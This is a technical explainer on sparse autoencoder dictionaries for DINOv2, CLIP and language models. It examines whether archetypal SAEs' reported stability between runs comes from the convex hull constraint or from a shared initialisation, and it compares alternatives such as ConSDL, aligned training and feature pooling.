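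Take the atoms $(6, 0)$ and $(4, 0)$ from the original triangle. Both point to the right, and their cosine is 1. After centring, they are $(4/3, 0)$ and $(-2/3, 0)$, with a cosine of −1. The atoms have not moved relative to the data, but the stability score would go from perfect agreement to complete opposition. (With the version of the score that ignores signs, it would return to 1.)

The same holds in any number of dimensions. Let $c_1, \dots, c_r$ be the centroids of centred activations, and let $p_j$ be the fraction of activations in cluster $j$. Weighting each centroid by the size of its cluster gives back the overall mean, which is now zero:

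$$\sum_j p_j\, c_j = 0, \qquad p_j > 0, \qquad \sum_j p_j = 1.$$

Choose any direction $u$. If the centroids span the space, some combination of them equals $u$, say $u = \sum_j a_j c_j$, where the numbers $a_j$ can have either sign. Adding a small multiple $t$ of this to the first sum gives

$$\sum_j (p_j + t a_j)\, c_j = t u.$$

Since every $p_j$ is positive, all the weights remain positive when $t$ is small enough. They may no longer sum to one, but dividing them by their total fixes that and changes only the length of the resulting vector, which is then a valid average of centroids that points along $u$. If the centred centroids span the space, an atom can therefore point in any direction, and only its length is limited.

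That limit on length does not restrict what a TopK SAE can represent. The hull contains a small ball of radius $\rho$ around the origin. If we multiply every atom of an ordinary TopK SAE with unit-length atoms by $\rho$, and divide the encoder's weights and biases by $\rho$, all the atoms lie in the hull. The pre-activations all grow by a factor of $1/\rho$, so the same $k$ features are active. The larger coefficients exactly cancel the shorter atoms, so every reconstruction is unchanged.

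On centred data, every ordinary TopK dictionary has an archetypal counterpart with the same directions and the same error. If two dictionaries have equal error without the convex hull constraint, their archetypal counterparts have equal error too. For example, when the activations spread evenly around the offset, the two dictionaries in the plane with atoms 45 degrees apart both fit in the centred hull once their atoms are short enough.

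Fel and colleagues added the residual $\delta$ because k-means leaves out the extreme points that perfect reconstruction would need. But with centred data, atoms in the hull of the centroids can already point in any direction, so an A-SAE with $\delta = 0$ could in principle match any TopK SAE. If the residual still improves reconstruction, either the data were not centred or training had trouble finding solutions that were already available.

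### Which case applies to DINOv2

It is unclear whether Fel and colleagues centred their activations, so it is worth estimating how much agreement between runs the convex hull constraint could produce on its own if they did not subtract the mean.

On Brzozowski and Chung's rabbit images, the offset was about 0.65 times as long as a typical centroid's distance from the mean. If the centroids are spread evenly around the mean in 768 dimensions, the farthest of 32,000 reaches only

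$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 32{,}000}{768}} \approx 0.16$$

times that distance in the direction opposite to the offset. The uncentred hull would then lie entirely on one side of the origin, as the triangle did, and would exclude at least half of all directions. Real activations form clusters, so some centroids could reach farther back than this estimate suggests.

But the hull would be much wider than the triangle. The centroids' average cosine of 0.298 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, and two dictionaries made of unrelated centroids would score only about 0.4, even with each atom matched to its best counterpart. Atoms that averaged many centroids would look more alike because they would be closer to the mean. But they would also lie far from individual activations, and the RA-SAE's low OOD score suggests that its atoms did not. So an uncentred hull could explain some of the reported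 0.927, but probably not most of it.

In a larger experiment, reported in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an archetypal SAE on DINOv2 with 32,000 atoms, 128,000 centroids and only eight active atoms per token. The SAE explained more than 88% of the variance. A small number of its atoms formed pairs pointing in nearly opposite directions, such as one atom for white shirts and another for black shirts.

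Two atoms can be exactly opposite only if the hull contains the origin, because the line segment between them passes through the origin. Nearly opposite pairs mean that the hull at least comes close to the origin. The constraint therefore did not confine the atoms to a narrow cone in that experiment, and any agreement between runs would have needed another cause.

### What training may still favour

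A hull that allows every direction can still make some easier to reach, partly because it limits how long atoms can be. By the same estimate as above, an atom in a direction that no centroid aligns with closely can be at most about 16% as long as a typical centroid. Its coefficients must then be at least six times as large to have the same effect. An L1 penalty on them would also be at least six times as large, which would push training toward atoms near the centroids. TopK has no such penalty, but its encoder weights still have to grow before the short atom becomes useful.

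Another reason is that gradient descent acts on $W$ and not on the atoms. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the dictionary and $\eta$ the step size. Leaving aside the ReLU, the normalisation and the residual, a plain gradient step changes $W$ by $-\eta\, G C^\top$. Since $D = WC$, the atoms move by

$$\Delta D = -\eta\, G\, C^\top C.$$

In an ordinary SAE, the step would be $-\eta\, G$. The extra factor $C^\top C$ measures how much the centroids vary in each direction. If their spread is ten times as large in one direction as in another, the same gradient moves the atoms a hundred times as far in the first direction. In practice, researchers use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight's updates. This would change these ratios but would not restore the ordinary step.

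This preference could help runs agree by drawing their atoms towards the same high-variance directions, which might also explain the low stable rank. It could just as well slow the atoms' movement in the other directions and leave them near their initial centroids. Runs that start from the same centroids would then end up with similar dictionaries without having converged.

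## Whether the stability comes from the constraint or from a shared starting point

Brzozowski and Chung argue that the runs in the archetypal experiments agreed at the end of training because they had started from the same dictionary. To test this, they separated the effect of the convex hull constraint from that of the starting point, using a small set of DINOv2 activations and a language model.

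### Stability and stabilisation

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability from stabilisation. Runs are stable if their dictionaries agree at the end of training, and they stabilise if their dictionaries start out different and become more alike during training. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data favour one dictionary, because runs can agree without having learned anything. For example, two runs that start from the same dictionary and train with a step size of zero have a stability score of 1.

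A shared start can have the same effect even when training changes the weights. In the plane with evenly spread activations, dictionaries A and B have the same loss although their atoms are 45 degrees apart. If both runs start from A, they should stay close to it and score about 1. If one run starts from B instead, it should stay close to B, and the score should be about 0.71, even though the data and the loss function are the same.

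Brzozowski and Chung plot the distance between two runs throughout training. If the data make the runs converge, the distance starts high and falls. If the distance is zero from the first step, the runs started out the same, and the plot cannot show convergence. Ordinary SAEs also converge to some extent, so a falling distance is evidence for the effect of the hull constraint only if runs converge further with the constraint than without it.

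### What archetypal runs have in common before training

Fel and colleagues initialize $W$ as an identity matrix, so two runs with the same centroids start with identical dictionaries and a stability score of 1. Ordinary SAEs start from a different random dictionary for each seed. The published score of 0.927 for the RA-SAE therefore measures how much of the initial agreement remains after training, whereas the 0.542 for TopK measures how closely runs converge from unrelated starting points.

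The archetypal runs differed in their encoders' random starting weights and, according to Brzozowski and Chung, in the order of the batches. Both affect the atoms through the gradients, so a high score shows that the final dictionary is not very sensitive to them. But if an archetypal dictionary always starts from the same centroids, the runs do not test its sensitivity to its own initial weights, which were among the things Paulo and Belrose varied.

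The argument depends on whether the runs shared their centroids. Fel and colleagues changed only the random seed between runs, but they do not say whether each new seed also produced a new clustering. Brzozowski and Chung assume the centroids were shared, because k-means returns the same centroids when the data and its own seed are the same.

If each run had its own clustering, the starting dictionaries would have been quite different. An identity matrix for 2,000 atoms uses only the first 2,000 of the 32,000 centroids, and a second clustering would put different centroids in those positions. A score of 0.927 from such different starts would be strong evidence of stabilisation.

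### Removing the constraint and keeping the start

For their ablations, Brzozowski and Chung used the public notebook that accompanies the archetypal SAE paper. It trains SAEs for 20 epochs on DINOv2 patch activations from pictures of rabbits. They repeated the experiment on layer 6 of the language model Pythia-160m. In both cases they centred the activations, so a common offset could not make the dictionaries look alike. Distance here is one minus the stability score, so lower values mean more similar dictionaries:

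| SAE | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 $R^2$ | Pythia distance | Pythia $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal, hull projection off | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| Standard TopK, started from the centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The last two rows are identical because they describe the same model. When Brzozowski and Chung switched off the projection, they froze $W$, removed the length limit on $\Lambda$ and let $\Lambda$ serve as a free dictionary that starts at the centroids. This is equivalent to a standard TopK SAE started from the centroids, so with the same seeds the two programs perform the same calculations at every step. The match confirms that the code works as intended, but the two rows count as only one piece of evidence.

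The DINOv2 experiment therefore covers three of the four combinations needed to separate the constraint from the start:

| | Different random starts | Shared centroid start |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.433 | 0.068 |
| Hull constraint | Not measured | 0.243 |

Without the constraint, giving the runs a shared starting point lowers the distance between them from 0.433 to 0.068. Adding the constraint raises it to 0.243. So in this setting, a shared starting point is enough to make the runs agree, even without the constraint. The comparison lacks constrained runs with different starting points, which would show whether the constraint helps when the starting point isn't shared.

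Brzozowski and Chung suggest that k-means helps by placing atoms in dense regions of the data, so they don't have to move as far. They did not try starting both runs from the same *random* dictionary. If that also gave a distance near 0.07, the shared start would explain the agreement, rather than the quality of the centroids.

The archetypal runs also started at a distance of zero and ended at 0.243, so a shared start does not guarantee agreement. Brzozowski and Chung argue that the distance between archetypal runs cannot exceed $2\delta$, where $\delta$ is the limit on the residual. But $\delta$ only limits how far an atom can lie outside the hull of the centroids, and changes in $W$ can still move the atom anywhere inside the hull. They used $\delta = 1$ in a longer experiment on Pythia, which makes the supposed bound 2, the largest possible cosine distance.

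The extra drift may occur because an archetypal atom has a separate weight for every centroid. The Adam optimiser tends to change weights by similar amounts at each step, and many small changes can add up to a large movement of the atom.

The constraint also made reconstruction worse, especially on Pythia, where $R^2$ fell from 0.914 to 0.758. Fel and colleagues found almost no such drop on ImageNet, where their SAEs explained about 89% of the variance. In the rabbit experiment, no method explained more than 57.3%. The notebook is a small demonstration, and its results may not hold in the published setting.

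### Training from different starts

Brzozowski and Chung tested the missing combination on Pythia-160m. They trained pairs of SAEs with 4,096 atoms and 20 active features on 50 million tokens, and every 100 steps they recorded the mean distance from each atom to its nearest neighbour in the other run. To give the archetypal SAEs different starts, they drew $W$ and the residual at random for each seed but kept the centroids the same.

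| SAE | Distance before training | Distance after 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK, random start | High | About 0.17 |
| Archetypal, random start | About 0.88 | About 0.35 |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0 | About 0 |

The archetypal runs with random starts converged, but they ended about twice as far apart as the standard ones. Brzozowski and Chung describe this as roughly half the rate of convergence, which is fair if the distance shrinks by a constant percentage per step. In absolute terms, if the standard runs also started near 0.88, the distance between the archetypal runs fell about three quarters as much (0.53 compared with 0.71).

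This is the most direct evidence against the claim that the hull brings runs together. However, the random start may have put the archetypal SAEs at a disadvantage. Suppose each row of $W$ starts as 4,096 random numbers between 0 and 1, scaled to sum to one. Every atom is then close to an equal average of all the centroids. If the centroids point in unrelated directions, the part of an atom that distinguishes it from the others has a length of only about

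$$\frac{0.58}{\sqrt{4096}} \approx 0.9\%$$

of a typical centroid's, where 0.58 is the standard deviation of the random numbers divided by their mean.

On centred data, the equal average is likely to be close to zero, so the atoms would start very short. The random residual might then determine most of their direction. Cosine distance ignores length, so a starting value of 0.88 would not show that the atoms are short. Very short atoms need large coefficients to contribute much to a reconstruction, which could slow early training even if the hull constraint itself does no harm.

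A fairer test would start each run from a different selection of centroids. That was impossible in this experiment because it had exactly as many centroids as atoms, so any selection of 4,096 distinct centroids would have given the same dictionary in a different order.

The two Pythia experiments also gave different results after a shared start. The distance between the archetypal runs stayed at about zero for 50 million tokens, but ended at 0.170 in the ablation. The experiments used different text, training lengths and distance measures. The measures usually give similar results, so the difference more likely comes from the training.

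### What the public code shows

The archetypal SAE paper describes standardising the activations, but Brzozowski and Chung's audit found that neither the public notebook nor the accompanying library, Overcomplete, centres or standardises them before k-means or during training.

This shows how the notebook produces its results, but not how Fel and colleagues obtained the ImageNet scores. They could have standardised the ImageNet activations in a separate script when they extracted them from the vision model. Confirming or ruling this out would require the code or the stored activations from those runs.

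The argument about the starting point does not depend on the answer, because the identity matrix appears in both the paper's printed code and the public library, and the ablations gave their result on centred data. Brzozowski and Chung also object, at least for language models, to the second half of standardisation, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation, because it gives special status to the coordinates in which the model happens to store its activations. That objection concerns which hull the method should use and does not affect whether the runs shared a starting point.

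They also examined the code of Song and colleagues, who had found TopK SAEs relatively stable on language models. The code sets the random state for the batches once, so every run uses the activations in the same order, but it gives the initial weights a new seed each time. A "different seed" can therefore change only the initial weights in one study and only the batch order in another.

### How far the critique reaches

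Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that they used one image class, one layer of one language model and one set of hyperparameters, and that longer training could change the ranking. They compared two runs per condition and do not report how much the distance varies between pairs of runs. The drop from 0.433 to 0.068 is hard to dismiss as noise, but the smaller gap between 0.200 and 0.170 on Pythia could be noise. They also did not track the distance between runs during training for any vision model, although the original claim was about vision.

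They present their own competing method in *Aligned Training* (2026), where they repeat the claim that the stability of archetypal SAEs is an artefact of shared initialisation. The paper cites the same experiments, so it is not independent support for that claim.

Choi and colleagues left the archetypal SAE out of their independent comparison, where including it could have helped answer this question. They tried to reproduce it in their settings but could not get results stable enough to compare reliably. This suggests that the method is hard to train outside its original setting, but it doesn't show whether successful runs would have produced similar dictionaries.

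The critique also leaves open whether the hull constraint is useful for other reasons. Fel and colleagues tested whether SAEs can separate known objects in four-object collages. On DINOv2, the A-SAE averaged 94.8% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for TopK and 76.8% for k-means. Good centroids alone therefore cannot explain the result. But the comparison did not include a TopK SAE started from centroids, so it does not show how much of the gain comes from the constraint.

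Fel and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the critique, and their own accounts of the method predate it. Their March 2025 blog post does not discuss the shared start. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, from October 2025, uses the archetypal SAE because Fel and colleagues expected it to give reproducible dictionaries. The paper describes its 32,000-atom dictionary as "initialized at random", which does not match the identity matrix in the earlier code. If the description is accurate, comparing that dictionary with one from another random start would test whether the method stabilises dictionaries on DINOv2.

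### Fixing the start on purpose

A shared start can be useful even if the hull contributes nothing to stability. Two laboratories that use the same centroids can obtain similar dictionaries, refer to the same features and check each other's results. In the rabbit experiment, the standard TopK SAE started from centroids produces the most similar dictionaries, with a loss of only 0.003 in $R^2$.

Such agreement is evidence about the vision model only if the centroids do not depend on an arbitrary choice. K-means also starts randomly and can return different clusters for the same data. Choi and colleagues, who used it to compare the overall structure of dictionaries, reran it on a single dictionary to measure this variation. To test whether a fixed start is more than a convention, a researcher could cluster two separate samples of images, train an SAE from each set of centroids and compare the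 resulting dictionaries. If they differ, publishing one set of centroids makes the output repeatable, but the choice between the two dictionaries is still arbitrary.

Gerasimov and colleagues built a starting point from features that they had checked for recurrence across runs, using SAEs trained on GPT-2. They pooled the features of several independent runs, removed near-duplicates and estimated how often each feature reappeared. They then initialized new SAEs with the 16,384 features that reappeared most often and trained them briefly. These SAEs explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones, while SAEs initialized with the features that reappeared least often did much worse.

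The selected features had already appeared in runs with different random starts, before the start was fixed, so their recurrence was evidence about the data. Additional training still replaced some of them with features that reappear less often. Keeping the dictionary stable may therefore require limiting how much training changes a well-chosen start.

### An experiment that would settle the question

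A decisive test would train ordinary and archetypal SAEs from exactly the same starting dictionaries, on centred DINOv2 activations from ImageNet. Choi and colleagues' protocol is a good basis, since it has three seeds per setting, matched sparsity and public code. With 3,072 atoms and 32,000 centroids, there are enough centroids to give each seed its own selection. Both kinds of SAE would train from three starts:

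| Starting atoms | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The same centroids in every run | How far runs drift from a shared start |
| Non-overlapping selections from one set of centroids | Whether the constraint brings separate runs together |
| Centroids from separate samples of images | Whether the whole procedure gives the same result on new data |

Two further conditions would use only ordinary SAEs. In one, each run would start from a different random dictionary, which is the usual baseline. In the other, every run would start from the same random dictionary, which would show whether a shared start is enough to make the results stable or whether the start also has to consist of centroids.

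The non-overlapping selections matter most. If the hull constraint causes the stability, archetypal runs should end closer together than ordinary runs that started from the same selections. If they end no closer together, the constraint does not explain the published stability. Some centroids in different selections will already be similar, so researchers would need to measure the distance between runs from the first step. They should also record how far each atom moves from its starting point, because if the atoms barely move, k-means mostly determined the dictionary.

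With three seeds, these eight conditions require 24 runs, which is feasible. Choi and colleagues measured a training time of about 0.24 microseconds per CLIP token for a TopK SAE with 3,072 atoms on an H100 GPU. At that speed, one pass through 1.2 million images with 197 tokens each takes about a minute, excluding the time to compute the vision model's activations. Rebuilding an archetypal dictionary from 32,000 centroids at every step would increase the arithmetic by roughly 40% at their batch size.

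## Other ways to make runs agree

The archetypal SAE restricts where atoms can lie. Other methods drop this restriction and change how training computes the codes, how the encoder relates to the decoder, or how many runs or vision models contribute to one dictionary.

### Solving for each code

Choi and colleagues suspect that encoder errors drive runs apart, so their method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), has no encoder. For each activation $x$, it finds the code by solving

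$$\min_{z \ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|x - b - W_{\text{dec}}\,z\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1.$$

The solver is FISTA, a standard algorithm for such problems. It starts with all coefficients at zero. Each step adjusts the coefficients to reduce the reconstruction error, subtracts a small fixed amount from all of them and sets any negative ones to zero. A momentum term speeds up convergence. ConSDL takes 30 steps per activation in the timing tests.

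In the worked example from the first section, the activation minus the offset was $(1.28, 1.54)$. With $\lambda = 0.3$, the first step gives the code (0.49, 0.62, 0.85, 0), which spreads the activation over three overlapping atoms. Further steps converge to (0, 0, 1.70, 0). Once the third atom accounts for most of the activation, using either of the others would reduce the error by less than it would increase the penalty.

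The L1 penalty has shrunk the third atom's coefficient from its correct value of 2.00 to 1.70. ConSDL corrects this in a second stage called refitting, which keeps the atoms that FISTA selected and adjusts their coefficients without the penalty. This brings the third atom's coefficient back to 2.00.

The third part penalizes similar atoms that are active together. For each active atom, ConSDL finds the most similar other atom that is active on the same activation. If their cosine similarity $s$ exceeds a margin $\mu$, the loss grows roughly as $(s - \mu)^2$. Two similar atoms that are never active together incur no penalty.

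During training, ConSDL alternates between computing the codes for a batch with the dictionary fixed and updating the dictionary's atoms with the codes fixed.

### Results on CLIP and DINOv2

Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six SAE designs on CLIP ViT-B/16 and DINOv2. The six include the Matryoshka SAE and the iSAE. A Matryoshka SAE trains the first part of its dictionary to reconstruct activations without the rest. The iSAE, from *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, allows negative coefficients and discourages different sparse codes from producing nearly the same reconstruction.

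The table gives averages over three dictionary sizes and three levels of sparsity. "Atoms" is the mean matched cosine between runs, and "codes" is the mean coefficient correlation (MCC):

| Method | CLIP atoms | CLIP codes | DINOv2 atoms | DINOv2 codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| TopK | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| BatchTopK | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
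| Matryoshka | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| MP-SAE | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| iSAE | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| ConSDL | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

ConSDL scores highest in every column, but its lead on atoms is small. When two language models are included, its average scores are 0.84 for atoms and 0.78 for codes, 1.9% and 13.3% above the strongest competitor on each measure. MP-SAE comes closest on atoms, but up to 38% of its DINOv2 atoms are near-duplicates, which can inflate its score. The iSAE's low code scores may partly reflect its signed coefficients, because if two runs learn opposite versions of an atom, their codes correlate negatively.

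ConSDL's advantage also depends on dictionary size. With 3,072 atoms on DINOv2, an ordinary TopK SAE agrees across runs about as well as ConSDL when 32 or 64 atoms are active, and slightly better on codes. With 12,288 atoms and 64 active, ConSDL scores 0.80 for atoms and 0.75 for codes, compared with 0.60 and 0.51 for TopK. A researcher who needs only a small dictionary for DINOv2 may gain little from ConSDL, which takes more compute.

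Large ConSDL dictionaries also reconstruct CLIP less well. With 12,288 atoms, they explain 90–92% of the variance, compared with 94–96% for TopK. The choice of settings may have favoured ConSDL. For ConSDL and the L1 SAE, Choi and colleagues tried several penalty strengths near each target sparsity and kept the one that best combined high agreement with few wasted atoms. They could not do this for TopK, because $k$ fixes its sparsity. However, in the one CLIP configuration where they varied ConSDL's settings systematically, several choices beat the strongest competitor.

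There is no direct comparison with archetypal SAEs, which Choi and colleagues could not train stably enough to include.

### Finer concepts

In the largest CLIP dictionary with 128 active atoms, about 9,000 ConSDL atoms recur with an average cosine above 0.7, compared with about 4,000 for the L1 SAE. Many of the extra atoms seem to split broad concepts into parts. For example, one L1 atom responds to beer in general, while five ConSDL atoms that have a cosine above 0.7 with it respond to more specific things such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses.

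The five atoms have cosines of about 0.5 with one another, as expected if each consists of a shared "beer" direction plus a part of its own. If each atom has a cosine of 0.7 with the shared direction and the remaining parts are perpendicular to one another, any two atoms have a cosine of $0.7 \times 0.7 = 0.49$.

The same arithmetic affects comparisons between runs. Even if two runs split "beer" into completely different parts, their matched atoms would still score about 0.49. Agreement on the broad concept alone therefore raises the average score. The count of 9,000 is less affected because its threshold is stricter.

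Finer atoms are not always more useful. Choi and colleagues measured the average precision with which a few atoms could detect each class in six image datasets. On CLIP with 12,288 atoms, ConSDL's best single atom per class averaged 0.52, ahead of 0.49 for the next-best method. But on DINOv2 with five atoms per class, ConSDL averaged 0.50, below TopK's 0.53.

### Agreement from duplicate atoms

To see what each part contributes, Choi and colleagues removed refitting, the similarity penalty or both. These are the results on CLIP with 12,288 atoms and roughly 128 active:

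| Variant | Atoms | Codes | Near-duplicate atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding only | 0.84 | 0.72 | 9,270 |
| With refitting | 0.85 | 0.70 | 5,564 |
| With similarity penalty | 0.70 | 0.49 | 56 |
| Full method | 0.78 | 0.66 | 1 |

Someone choosing by agreement alone would reject the full method in favour of a dictionary in which 45% or 75% of the atoms are near-duplicates. (The full method's code score is uncertain, since Choi and colleagues also report 0.744 for the same setting.)

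After the strictest merging of duplicates, the version with refitting but no similarity penalty scores 0.78, like the full method, but has only about 7,250 atoms instead of 12,288. The similarity penalty therefore seems to add distinct atoms without improving agreement between runs.

Refitting matters more on the language model Pythia-160M. With sparse coding alone, 9,767 of the 12,288 atoms are dead and the score is 0.29. Adding refitting eliminates the dead atoms and raises the score to 0.84.

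### The price of a code

Solving for every code makes training take about ten times as long. On an H100 GPU, ConSDL with 12,288 atoms takes 8.8 microseconds per CLIP token, compared with 0.84 for TopK. One pass through ImageNet takes about 37 minutes instead of three and a half, excluding the time to run CLIP. FISTA accounts for three quarters of ConSDL's training time.

The method is also slower after training because it still has no encoder. Computing the codes for new images takes about 23 times as long as with TopK at this size, which is manageable for analysing a few thousand images but more of a burden for searching a large collection.

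### Constraining the weights

Brzozowski and Chung's *Aligned Training* keeps the encoder but ties each of its rows to the corresponding atom. If $w$ is the encoder row and $d$ the atom, training enforces

$$w \cdot d = 1.$$

The motivation comes from the simplest case, in which only one feature is active and the activation is, say, $2d$. With no biases, the encoder gives the coefficient $w \cdot 2d$, which is correct only if $w \cdot d = 1$. In ordinary SAEs, $w \cdot d$ is close to 1 for many features and close to 0 for many others. Features with a higher $w \cdot d$ are more likely to have a counterpart in another SAE (correlation 0.65).

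Training adjusts a free vector $a$ and computes the encoder row from it:

$$w = a + \frac{1 - a \cdot d}{\|d\|^2}\, d.$$

For example, if $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $a = (1, 0.2)$, then $a \cdot d = 0.76$. Adding $0.24\,d$ gives $w = (1.144, 0.392)$, whose dot product with $d$ is 1. The method adds no new settings to tune.

On the language model Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 features, dictionaries from different seeds were closer to each other throughout training with the constraint than without it. Brzozowski and Chung attribute this to the constraint stopping the encoder from rotating independently of the decoder. But the constraint fixes only one number per encoder row, so in 768 dimensions the row can still vary in 767 directions.

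Another possible explanation is that aligned training nearly eliminates dead features, which make up about 20% of the dictionary in ordinary ReLU SAEs with 4,096 features. Dead features match no better than chance, so reviving them could raise the average even if the other features agreed no better than before. Comparing only live features would test this. Brzozowski and Chung evaluated the method only on two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, so its effect on vision models is unknown.

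Jedryszek and Crook instead add a penalty on the squared size of the encoder and decoder weights. If training holds the atoms at unit length, the decoder's part of the penalty is constant, so the penalty shrinks only the encoder. On MNIST pixels, 22.5% of live features recurred by the strict test when training started each encoder row equal to its atom and kept the atoms at unit length. Without these two conditions, 2.9% recurred.

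On the language model Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the share of live features that passed the strict test from under 2% to about 35%. But it also left most of the dictionary dead, with only 1,699 of 16,384 features still live at 40 active features per token. The number of recurring features therefore rose much less than their share did, from at most about 330 to about 600.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from the smaller effective dictionary. This is plausible, because smaller TopK dictionaries agreed much better in the CLIP results even without a weight penalty. Training an unpenalised SAE with about 1,700 features on Pythia-70M would test the idea directly.

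### Combining runs or vision models

Gerasimov and colleagues built their starting dictionary for GPT-2 by pooling, which keeps the features that many runs find. As they added more source runs, the most frequent features soon filled almost the entire new dictionary.

If a feature appears in half of all runs, a pool of ten runs has about a one in a thousand chance of missing it. Rare features are harder to rank because ten runs give only a rough estimate of how often a feature recurs. The less reproducible features that reappeared during further training probably help reconstruction.

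Gerasimov and colleagues tested pooling only on language models, but it would be practical for vision. Ten TopK runs with 12,288 atoms on CLIP take about as much computing time as one ConSDL run. However, pooling can only select from what the individual runs find, so it will miss any concept that they all miss.

The universal SAE of Thasarathan and colleagues combines three vision models instead of several runs. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one code. At each training step, the method picks one model at random and encodes its activations. It then uses the resulting code to reconstruct the activations of all three models for the same images:

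$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{3} \|A^{(j)} - Z\,D^{(j)}\|_F.$$

Here $Z$ contains the codes from the chosen model, and $D^{(j)}$ is the dictionary for model $j$. Each step updates only the chosen model's encoder and decoder. Feature 500 in DINOv2's dictionary corresponds to feature 500 in SigLIP's by construction, so no matching is needed.

A second joint training run could still find different shared concepts. Thasarathan and colleagues report that joint training finds some shared concepts that SAEs trained on single models do not. That difference can be attributed to joint training only if it exceeds the difference between two ordinary SAEs trained on the same model from different seeds.

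### Different starts and tied solutions

The methods rest on different assumptions, and researchers have tested them on different kinds of models:

| Method | Main assumption | Agreement between runs tested on |
|---|---|---|
| ConSDL | Activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and better codes help find them | CLIP, DINOv2 and two language models |
| Aligned training | A good feature's encoder row and atom have a product of 1 | Language models |
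| Weight penalty | The useful features survive when weights are small | MNIST pixels and a language model |
| Pooling | Features that recur across runs are the ones to keep | Language models |

Universal SAEs align concepts across different vision models, on the assumption that the models share them. This is a separate problem from agreement between runs.

On vision models, ConSDL passes the test that Brzozowski and Chung call for, because its seeds change both the initial dictionary and the order of the data. Its scores are near 0.8, far above chance, so the runs became much more alike. There is similar evidence for aligned training and the weight penalty, but not on vision models.

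Pooling needs a different test, because the final SAE starts from features chosen in advance. A researcher could build two pools from separate sets of runs, train an SAE from each and compare the two dictionaries. If they agree, the pooling procedure as a whole is reproducible.

These methods do not guarantee agreement when several dictionaries fit equally well. In the earlier example with evenly spread activations in a plane, dictionary B is dictionary A rotated by 45 degrees. Rotating the atoms and encoder rows together preserves their lengths and dot products, and the activations are spread the same way after the rotation. ConSDL, aligned training and the squared weight penalty therefore do not favour A over B. In higher dimensions, such rotations can move atoms further apart, and pooling would tend to discard the affected atoms because they rarely recur.

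Training a universal SAE on DINOv2 and SigLIP together could sometimes make runs agree when several dictionaries fit DINOv2 equally well. If SigLIP's activations for the same images clustered along a few directions, a sparse code that suited SigLIP would also limit which atoms could work for DINOv2. A researcher could test this by training the universal SAE twice from different random dictionaries and checking whether its DINOv2 atoms agree better across runs than those of two ordinary TopK SAEs of the same size and sparsity.

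## Whether matched features have the same effect on the vision model

Someone who edits DINOv2 by removing a "sand" feature would expect removing the matching feature from another run to change the output in the same way. Stability scores and code correlations don't test this. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026), a study of how features connect across layers, points out that features with similar atoms can be active on different tokens.

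Suppose two runs each have a feature with the same atom, but on four patches of an image the first feature has coefficients (2, 2, 0, 0) and the second has (2, 0, 2, 0). Removing either feature changes the first patch in the same way, but the effects on the second and third patches differ. The squared difference between the two edits is 2² + 2² = 8, which is also the squared size of the first edit. By this measure, removing the second feature is no closer to removing the first than removing nothing is, even though the atoms have a cosine of 1.

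### The output test

Li compares the effects at the vision model's output. Let $h$ be an image's activations at the edited layer, $g$ the layers after it, and $a$ what one feature contributes to each token. Removing the feature changes the output by

$$\delta = g(h - a) - g(h).$$

Li then starts again from the unedited activations and removes the feature's match from another run, which gives a second change $\delta'$. The Hungarian algorithm chooses the match from the atoms' directions, and the second SAE computes its own codes. The output error is

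$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta' - \delta\|^2}{\sum \|\delta\|^2},$$

where the sums run over every output token of every test image. Identical effects give 0, and a match whose removal does nothing gives 1.

A pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two effects can be at most half as large as the first effect. If the second effect has the same direction as the first but half the size, the pair just passes. If the two effects are equally large, their cosine must be at least 0.875, which is an angle of at most about 29 degrees.

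Measuring every token avoids a problem that Noël (2026) identified in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*. Language-model researchers often measure a feature's effect only at the token where it is most active, and that token depends on the SAE. Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same initial weights, varying one training choice at a time. Two SAEs picked the same token for the same feature only 13.9% of the time. Measuring all six at the same tokens removed nearly all the apparent disagreement about which features had large effects.

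### How many matches pass

Li tested three combinations of vision model, layer and dictionary size, with five SAEs for each. A sample of 128 features per SAE gives 640 features, and matching each one to the other four runs gives 2,560 pairs. The test images were 500 COCO photographs that Li had not used for training:

| | DINOv2 layer 6 | SigLIP layer 11 | DINOv2 layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 6,144 | 6,144 | 3,072 |
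| Active features per token | 552 | 223 | 76 |
| Pairs that pass, of 2,560 | 304 (12%) | 1,057 (41%) | 1,790 (70%) |
| Features that pass into all four other runs, of 640 | 50 | 211 | 368 |

The choice of pass mark does not affect the order of the settings. A stricter mark of 0.1 gives 7.5%, 34% and 61%, and a looser one of 0.5 gives 16%, 46% and 75%. The results were also similar on 500 new images and when Li compared only the single vector per image that a classifier would use.

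The passing pairs are concentrated in a small group of features. If every pair at DINOv2 layer 6 had an independent 12% chance of passing, fewer than one of the 640 features would pass in all four other runs on average. Instead, 50 did, and they account for 200 of the 304 passing pairs. A feature that passes in one run is therefore much more likely than average to pass in the others.

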